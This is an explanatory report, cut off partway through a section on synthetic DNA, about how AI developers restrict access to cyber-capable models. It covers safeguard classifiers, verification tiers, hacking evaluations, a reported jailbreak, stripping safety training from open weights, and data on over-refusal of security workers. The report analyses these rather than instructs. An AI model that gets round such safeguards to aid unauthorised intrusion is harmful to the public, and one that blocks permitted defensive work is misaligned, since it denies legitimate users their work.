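# Criteria for restricting access to powerful AI models: safety reasons and commercial reasons

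## What restricted access to an AI model means

Access restriction, or gating, is the practice of offering an AI model, or one of its capabilities, only to users who meet certain conditions. The developer may publish those conditions or keep them private. Since early 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to some of their strongest tools for computer security work. Both give safety as the reason, but they also depend on income from selling access to models, so it is reasonable to ask whether safety or commercial interest led to a given restriction.

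Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do. Red teams do the same on a larger scale, imitating a whole attack. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes, from the applicant's side, how restricted access blocked this kind of work in April. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of git, the tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Helton received an error message about violative cyber content, with a link to a form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, filled in the form, and received approval a few days later.

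When Anthropic approves an applicant to its Cyber Verification Program, it changes what it blocks for that applicant but not the model itself. In a notice dated 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one applicant that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward) by default. The approval applied only to one organisation's account.

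A developer can set more than one level of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits a published flaw in a web framework, to check that a fix works. The default version refuses and refers the user to the access programme. The same model writes the code for a vetted defender. If the defender then asks to run the code against a live machine, the vetted version also refuses. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group under stronger verification, will do so.

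### Why a developer asks who the user is

Work of this kind is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a simple example. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from an owner who wants to fix it or an intruder who wants to break in. Anthropic makes the same point in its account of the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and puts penetration testing in "high-risk dual use", where legitimate work differs from harmful work only in who does it and under what authorisation. A user can claim both an identity and authorisation in a prompt, but the developer cannot verify either from the prompt alone.

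Developers respond with safeguards: training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. The filters are mostly classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. Because a classifier cannot check whether a user is authorised, the developer sets it to block broadly. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin disproportionately affects security workers. By August, many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

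A know-your-customer check is meant to establish who is asking for access. The term comes from banking, where, as Helton explains, a bank confirms who a customer is, works out what normal activity on the account looks like, and examines riskier customers more closely. An AI developer that uses this method ties offensive security work to a verified person or organisation. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI recommends such checks as "clear, objective criteria" for avoiding arbitrary decisions about who gets access. Proof of someone's identity is much weaker evidence of what they will do later, and OpenAI acknowledges on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the extra information to prevent all misuse.

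### Four things a developer can restrict

The least selective way to restrict access is to withhold the whole model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged able to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations could use the model, and Anthropic had no plan to make it generally available. Because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, everyone outside the programme also went without its help in ordinary programming, although that use was not the safety concern. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability to the model's general skill with code, which may be why the company could not remove that ability alone.

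A developer can instead train a specialised model and restrict only that one. OpenAI has done so since GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. Its GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more willing than GPT-5.5, with little added ability, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, from August, also received training in particular skills. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests (bypassing a login, say, or chaining several exploits) that each version completes:

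| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the outer filters removed for vetted users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

This internal OpenAI test measures how readily a model complies more than how good its work is. The jump from 2% to 95% is still informative, because refusals come from both the filters around a model and its training, and a tester whose approval lifts only the filters will still encounter the trained refusals. On another internal test, which involved finding flaws and writing them up, the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than Sol. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

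A developer can also restrict access by varying the safeguards on a shared model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the public gets it with all safeguards on, and approved users get it with some of them off. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. That average is of little use to a penetration tester, because most of a tester's work falls inside the blocked area. A developer can also lift safeguards one field at a time. For example, Anthropic planned to give selected life scientists the model with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters still on.

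Finally, a developer can restrict who may download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. The programmes described so far all keep the weights on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can withdraw access at any time. It cannot do so once a user has downloaded the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, judges gated downloads technically unreliable, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share the files and because users can more easily disable content filters on a local copy. Weights can also leak when the developer offers only hosted access, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI first offered such access. Solaiman still counts gating as a useful barrier,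 but she is also concerned that it concentrates power in the organisation that decides who gets access.

### From GPT-2 to the tiers of autumn 2026

Restrictions on weights have the longer history. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version at first and larger ones in May and August, while research partners studied those still held back. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It published the full weights in November, when others had already released larger models, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That result is about as consistent with the delay having worked as with the fear having been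 exaggerated.

The current programmes began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams could request invitations to more permissive models. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. A week later, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

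On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government and planned to admit further users in consultation with it. The government also issued a directive in June, and Anthropic temporarily suspended both models before restoring them.

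OpenAI introduced two access tiers under the name Daybreak on 10 August, days after delaying its next model, Astra, over the model's hacking ability. Daybreak Blue covers general models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red covers specialised models. Anthropic followed on 6 October with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

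### The same users for different reasons

Firms also use tiers to sell products. Market segmentation means dividing customers into groups and offering each group different terms to earn more. Economists call it versioning when a seller makes better and worse versions of one product and lets customers choose among them. Neither practice is improper, and ordinary AI subscriptions work this way.

Anthropic's programme has both safety and commercial conditions. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work. They must also be paying customers, and approved users on the Pro plan can reach Mythos 5.1 only with separately bought usage credits, as Anthropic explains in its answers on usage limits. The credit rule seems to be about price or scarce computing capacity. Only Enterprise and API customers may apply for Red Team Access. This rule improves security for a tool of this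 kind, because an Enterprise administrator can assign the permission role by role, which a Team plan does not allow, but it also steers red teams towards particular products.

Safety reasons are hardest to tell from commercial ones in the list of admitted users, which is often all that outsiders can see. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. A developer that cared only about safety might choose these companies because they maintain software that much of the world depends on, so each flaw they repair protects many people. The same list might suit a developer that cared only about revenue, since these companies can afford the planned price of Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out, which was $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Amazon, Google and Microsoft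 also run cloud platforms through which participants could reach the model. The free credits, worth up to $100 million, are not clear evidence of a safety motive either, since a gift to defenders can also win customers.

Developers may also have motives other than safety and revenue. Helton could not tell whether Anthropic's checks came from concern about harm or from a wish for legal cover once attackers start using its models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is excellent publicity, but concluded that the caution was probably warranted in this case. A single measure can also serve several motives. For example, a filter against distillation hinders both competitors and the spread of copies that lack safeguards. Identifying the reason for a restriction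 therefore requires evidence other than its name, above all what the capability can do, what applicants had to prove and whom the developer turned away.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

If a restriction goes further than safety requires, the first people harmed are the defenders without access. Willison, who writes as someone outside the group of trusted partners, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. That trade-off gets worse as comparable tools spread. In February, OpenAI expected that many cyber-capable models, some with downloadable weights, would soon be broadly available. Once they are, testers who are refused access will lack a tool that attackers can get elsewhere.

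Restricted access also puts smaller rivals of the admitted firms at a disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recalls that shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% when news of Mythos came out in March. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the launch partners Anthropic named in April. The other five, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable, were not, though some may have been among the 40 or so organisations it did not name. If the model is as good as Anthropic claims, a vendor with access can find flaws that a competitor without it will miss, and can tell customers so.

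If a developer errs in the other direction, by admitting the wrong people or by opening a dangerous capability to everyone because the sales are attractive, the harm falls on the public, including hospitals, schools, banks and the people who rely on them. They never applied for access, and they are the least likely to complain about the access rules. A tester who is turned away knows it and can object immediately, but a patient whose records end up with a criminal will seldom find out whether a model helped or on what terms the criminal got access to it.

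## Deciding whether a capability needs restricting

A developer weighing a restriction has to compare the harm attackers would do with open access to the harm defenders would fail to prevent without it. Nobody can estimate either harm for hacking ability in general, so the developer first has to name a threat and measure whether the model makes it worse. The developer can then check what attackers already have, estimate what excluded defenders would lose, and pick the mildest measure that deals with the threat.

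### Naming the threat

A useful description of a threat specifies an attacker, a target and something the attacker cannot do today. For example, a criminal gang may be able to buy stolen passwords to a hospital's network but lack the skill to take over the network once inside. Restricting access to a model could plausibly stop that gang, because the gang depends on tools that other people make. The restriction would do much less against a foreign intelligence service, which may build a comparable model or steal one.

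Which capability to test also depends on the threat. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, in 2021 did not need a major software flaw, because the company's remote-access login did not require a second proof of identity. Restricting a model's ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) would not have prevented that attack. A developer worried about similar attacks should test whether its model can find and break into badly configured systems.

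### Measuring the capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a test similar to the hospital example. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. The full attack has 32 steps, including mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the models had standard penetration-testing software and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI scored them on nine milestones.

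AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

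With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could fairly often differ by three successes by chance. The scores also did not determine access. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public but had it refuse most exploit work, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to the members of Project Glasswing.

AISI's simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody defends it, it has no detection tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. This finding is directly relevant to a gang already inside a hospital's network, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could help attack a well-defended bank.

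AISI also tracks how fast this ability is growing, using the time human experts need for the tasks that models can complete. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at narrow hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't use this set to measure the limit of its ability. A developer that restricts a model because of one test should expect the result to be out of date within months.

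### What attackers can already do

Marginal risk is the expected harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. A model can be very good at hacking and still carry little marginal risk if an attacker can download an equally good one. The comparison should cover free models, criminal toolkits, hired experts and commercial models, taking into account how well the commercial models' safeguards hold. People can disagree about that, as they did over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 (a way round its safeguards). If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed.

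The best-known argument that Mythos Preview added little comes from AISLE, a startup with a commercial interest in the answer because its own system finds and repairs software flaws using models from several developers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller models, most of them with downloadable weights, the relevant pieces of code from flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine. The smallest of them uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied more on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the full chain of errors, while Qwen3 32B classed the code as robust.

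Fort had already done the searching when he extracted the code, and searching is a large part of the work in a system with hundreds of thousands of files. He had also told the models that the FreeBSD function handled data arriving from the network. He acknowledges that the test does not show that open models can find a flaw and turn it into an attack on their own.

A reader then raised another objection, that GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model, still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. Fort ran six models three times each on the faulty and the repaired code. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repair every time, and three of the models never did. This weakens the original result considerably, because a defender learns little from a model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one.

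AISLE has since at least partly answered the objection about searching. Its *System Over Model* presents a free program that scans a whole codebase without hand-picked extracts. The program detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. AISLE says it also led to the discovery of new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed.

The evidence on writing exploits supports AISLE's argument much less. To attack FreeBSD, Mythos Preview had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of code through an opening of about 304 bytes, so it split the code across 15 requests. When Fort gave the smaller models this problem, none produced that solution. Several produced other solutions, but he did not run them.

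*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, draws a similar distinction. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. It found that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing members was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still separates the best models, and it thought earlier models were already very good at this task.

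A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading models at writing exploits in July. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the model's weights that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any program they like. The leading models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3's overall score, which includes credit for partial progress, was 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

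On this evidence, the case for restricting exploit writing in mid-2026 was much stronger than the case for restricting the search for flaws. This difference is also a reason not to withhold a whole model if the developer can restrict exploit writing separately.

### How long the difference lasts

An advantage over freely available tools is temporary, so the developer also needs to estimate when equivalents will appear. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. For each open model, AISI finds the earlier closed model with similar scores and counts the months between the two releases.

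The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On the test network The Last Ones, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, compared with roughly $85 with either version of Opus. But the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. It occasionally refused a task, but complied when the testers asked again.

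AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models. It does not claim that open models will catch up with Mythos Preview on the same schedule, since the closed models in its comparison came out before the jump in April. The lag can also differ between capabilities. In July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, but it was still far behind the leading models at writing complete exploits. A developer should therefore estimate the lag for the capability it restricts.

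### What excluded defenders lose

The loss to excluded defenders is likewise the difference between what they could do with the restricted model and what they can do with the best tool still available to them. Results from the admitted firms tend to overstate this loss. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But Glasswing members also had free credits, and some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better tool.

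The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests a smaller loss. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages in this work are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Those advantages still matter to a small team, which has to check every report.

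Penetration testers probably lose more from a restriction, since writing exploits is part of their job and no open model does it nearly as well. This makes the decision harder, because the capability with the highest marginal risk is also the one that excluded defenders can least easily replace. When there is a strong case for restricting it, there is also a strong case for giving testers access quickly.

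### Choosing the least restrictive measure

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller access than the general public, so that defence gains more than attack. A framework published under this name in 2025, for developers of models with hacking ability, divides the options into three approaches:

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk, or open models already match the capability | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
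| Manage Access | Medium risk, and some higher-risk cases | Verified defenders, often in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as giving small criminal groups the abilities of a state | A few closely monitored defenders | Most defenders go without while some attackers may obtain similar tools |

The approaches lie on a scale, and a developer can mix them. Even under Deny by Default, it should normally look for some defenders who can use the capability safely. The framework has six steps:

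1. Assess the model's hacking and defensive abilities, including what others could add with further training or better tools.
2. Set a specific goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source software.
3. Grade the defenders who could serve that goal, and select among them.
4. Choose one of the three approaches.
5. Plan the organisational side, such as early access and support for defenders.
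6. Plan the technical side: identity checks, limits on what each user can do, and monitoring.

For the first step, the developer can use a scale from AISI that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall level is its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level enough for wider access. The framework uses capability as a proxy for risk because modeling every threat is hard. This is practical, but a developer that relied on the score alone could restrict a capability attackers already have.

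The third step grades defenders by maturity and criticality. Maturity is how securely an organisation works and how readily it can adopt the tool. Criticality is how much other people depend on the organisation. As a baseline for receiving advanced capabilities, an organisation should also have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, a way to oversee its own use of the model, and a record of resolving security incidents.

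"Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services, score high on both maturity and criticality and come first. Energy companies and other "low-maturity critical actors" also have high priority, but many of them could not run such a model safely, so the developer may do better to equip the security firms that protect them. Independent researchers are "force multipliers", with high maturity and low criticality. They are numerous and hard to supervise, and would probably be among the first to lose access if the model became more dangerous.

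A developer can sometimes help defenders without giving them the full model. It can offer a version that handles only certain security tasks, which at least keeps anyone who misuses it from getting dangerous knowledge in other fields, such as biology. Alternatively, the developer or a government can keep the model and run penetration tests for other organisations. A hospital could then learn where it is vulnerable without any of its staff having to qualify for access.

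Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a more general system for regulators that covers every field. Its lowest tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously or download. The middle tier, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations may use models in the frontier tier, their use is fully logged, and nobody may publish the weights.

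Four measures decide a model's tier: its capability, how far it can act on its own, how serious the consequences are in its field, and a combined measure of its declared use and demonstrated safety. Each points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one applies:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage/safety)

A limited model that can act for long periods without supervision may therefore end up in the top tier. The regulator then sets a maximum acceptable risk and allows the widest access that keeps risk below that level. This includes a version of the least-restrictive principle, but the decision also needs to account for what attackers can already get elsewhere, which none of the four measures reflects, and for the harm to excluded defenders, which the formula does not count against a restriction.

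Neither proposal is based on a trial of the access scheme it recommends. The differential access framework draws on past attacks, market shares and earlier research to argue that some defenders protect far more people than others. Toh and Jain collect no new data. They cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model for under $200. These experiments are good evidence against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but they don't support the choice of three tiers. The differential access framework is more useful for writing admission rules because it deals with who would benefit. MAIAM's main contribution is its recommendation that an independent body assign the tiers, so that a developer does not decide on its own how dangerous its product is.

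### When a restriction stops being worth it

Developers have lifted restrictions before, and simple arithmetic shows why the timing matters. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a restriction averts 10 units of harm a month until equivalent tools appear after 5 months, and costs defenders 4 units a month for as long as it lasts. If the developer lifts it after T months, the net benefit is:

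10 × min(T, 5) − 4 × T

If the restriction is lifted at month 5, it averts 50 units of harm and causes 20, for a net benefit of 30. If it is lifted at month 12, it still averts 50 but causes 48, for a net benefit of 2. The net benefit falls to zero halfway through the thirteenth month.

The result depends heavily on when equivalents arrive. The calculation assumes 5 months, but across AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, a twelve-month restriction would be between 8 units worse and 22 units better than no restriction.

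The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Equivalents seldom arrive all at once, as Kimi K3's uneven results suggest, so the restriction's benefit would probably shrink gradually. The harm to defenders might fall as they adopt the same open tools, or rise because attackers now have those tools too. Flaws that defenders with access repair during the restriction stay repaired after it ends, which could justify a longer restriction if repairs are slow. The model also treats harm as steady and certain, although one rare attack on a power grid could outweigh years of ordinary losses.

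A developer can end an overlong restriction the next day but cannot recall published weights, which is a reason for more caution with weights than with hosted access. The calculation also leaves out the developer's income. If restricted access sells at a higher price, the developer may gain from the extra seven months even though defenders lose 28 units, so it should not be the only one to judge when equivalents have arrived.

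## What older dual-use regimes require of applicants

A developer that restricts a capability must decide who may apply for access, what applicants must prove and who judges the applications. Four older American dual-use regimes have rules on these questions, covering dangerous pathogens, exports, synthetic DNA and early notice of software flaws. Government agencies decide on pathogens and exports, while the company that supplies the DNA or the information decides in the other two.

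### Dangerous pathogens

The US health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold "select agents", organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The list includes the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. Federal regulations require a certificate to possess, use or transfer a listed agent, except in exempt cases (eCFR, *§ 73.7 Registration and related security risk assessments*).

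Most applicants are organisations rather than individual scientists. According to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 organisations had a certificate at the end of 2024, of which 36% were academic and 17% commercial. An applicant describes its facilities and planned work, and lists the agents it wants and everyone who will have access to them. Inspectors then visit the laboratory to check that it matches the application, and the programme issues a certificate only once the laboratory meets all the requirements.

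Each certificate covers particular agents and activities at one physical location (a room, a building or a group of buildings). A laboratory needs an amendment before it adds a room or changes its experiments. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments that required staff review, about four per registered organisation. More than half changed existing work plans or their attachments. Tying approval to a purpose lets inspectors compare the work with what was approved, but it produces a lot of paperwork.

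Every registered organisation must also name a responsible official, who has the authority to act for it and must ensure that it follows the rules. The agriculture department's version of the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires this official to be physically present at the site, because problems such as spills cannot be dealt with by video call. An organisation that loses its official may continue only if it appoints a government-approved replacement.

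Under eCFR's *§ 73.10 Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, the government must also assess and approve each person before a laboratory gives them access. An FBI unit does the assessment by searching electronic records for facts that legally disqualify someone, such as unlawful presence in the country or a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. For a private company, the assessment extends to anyone who owns at least half of it. Cleaners and repair staff also need approval or an approved escort unless the laboratory keeps the agents out of their reach, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

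The programme granted 4,210 personal approvals in 2024, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Four people appealed that year, and none succeeded. The low number of refusals could mean that unsuitable people seldom apply, or that a records search seldom identifies them. A records search can't detect bad intentions in someone with a clean record. For the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, called Tier 1, section 73.11 of the regulations also requires a suitability assessment before access and continued assessment afterwards.

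New laboratories can wait years for registration. The programme had 15 applications for new registrations in 2024, 12 of them from earlier years. It approved seven, including one from 2019, and six were still pending at the end of the year. The annual report does not explain the individual delays, some of which may have occurred because the applicants' laboratories were not ready.

Applicants still have duties after they are approved. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and can inspect without warning. A laboratory needs permission to transfer an agent to another laboratory, and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Its registration lasts at most three years, as do personal approvals. FindLaw's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, which gives the parallel rule for plant diseases, includes a right to appeal against a refusal.

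The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains that inspectors' findings can range from low risk to an immediate threat that stops some or all work. In 2024 the programme suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one organisation to agriculture department investigators over its inventory and records, and another began a formal plan to correct its failings. The programme aims to deliver each inspection report within 30 business days. It met that target for all 197 reports in 2024 and, according to its later summary, for 88% of 164 reports in 2025.

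The programme's safety record looks good. The programme reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since 2003, and it knows of no resulting illness among the public. This record doesn't show how many attacks the rules prevented, because attacks with these agents are rare anyway. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024, of which eight were record-keeping errors and one turned out to be recoverable. They also reported 273 releases, including needlestick injuries and spills, and 190 of these were at unregistered laboratories. Many unregistered laboratories test patient samples and may not know that a select agent is present until they have handled it, so admission rules do little to protect their staff.

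A 2010 presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warned that differences between agencies' practices could make compliance expensive and complicated enough to discourage legitimate research. It called for a Tier 1 list so that the strictest measures could focus on the highest-risk agents. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. The rules may have contributed, although the three organisations that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

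### Exports

In export licensing, the applicant is usually the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. An otherwise unrestricted item can need a licence if the exporter knows it is meant for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme.

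The application must identify the buyer, any intermediaries and the final user, and describe the end use. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the regulations, lists warning signs such as a buyer who won't explain what a product is for, or who declines the installation and training that normally come with it. Exporters must investigate any warning signs they notice, and can't escape responsibility by avoiding the answer. BIS can also have officials visit the recipient before it decides on a licence, or after the goods arrive.

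BIS decides licence applications with the departments of Defense, State and Energy, and disagreements can go up to the President. Under the regulations, the agencies have 90 calendar days to resolve an application or refer it to the President. The wait can be longer because the count excludes some steps, including checks on the recipient abroad. A licence generally lasts four years, and exporters must keep their records for five.

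The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that exporters need a licence to supply, often for every item under the regulations. BIS often starts from a presumption of refusal when it reviews these licence applications. A committee drawn from several departments can add a party by majority vote if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the party threatens American security or foreign policy interests. A listed party can ask to be removed, but the committee's vote to remove it must be unanimous.

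A list of restricted names misses related companies unless the rules extend to them. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies that listed parties own by 50% or more, but it suspended this rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Without the rule, a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, although exporters must still watch for signs that the goods will end up with the parent. AI developers face the same problem if they check the name on an account but not who owns the company.

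The regulations also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technical knowledge or source code to a foreign national at its American office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The employer may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer can join a project. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents or to people with refugee or asylum status in the United States.

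A deemed-export rule is simple to apply, because an employer can check nationality from documents. But nationality is a crude substitute for evidence about what a person will do. The rule can delay a trustworthy foreign engineer, and it does nothing about a citizen who intends to leak the same material. It works best where a foreign government could plausibly pressure a person or benefit from the knowledge, and much less well where the main concern is an ordinary criminal.

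Export controls on hacking tools show how a badly drafted rule can hurt defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added items related to "intrusion software" to its control list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a broad American version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Security researchers objected that the rule would cover routine sharing of information about software flaws and the response to ongoing attacks. The Wassenaar states exempted both activities in 2017, and the revised American rule took effect in March 2022.

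An exception in that rule, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (section 740.22 of the regulations), lets companies send controlled security tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. It does not cover Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and exports to the governments of some other countries, including China, qualify only in narrow circumstances. Most private buyers in China are also excluded, but banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies can qualify. The exception also allows for disclosing flaws and responding to incidents.

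The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool against a system without the system owner's permission. AI developers use the same distinction to try to tell penetration testers from attackers. BIS leaves it to the exporter to apply the test, and the exporter is liable for getting it wrong. Self-assessment is much faster than a licence application, but it depends on the exporter knowing its customer.

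### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that build it from a sequence the customer supplies. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), points out that someone with no legitimate purpose could buy genetic material for a harmful organism instead of stealing or growing the organism.

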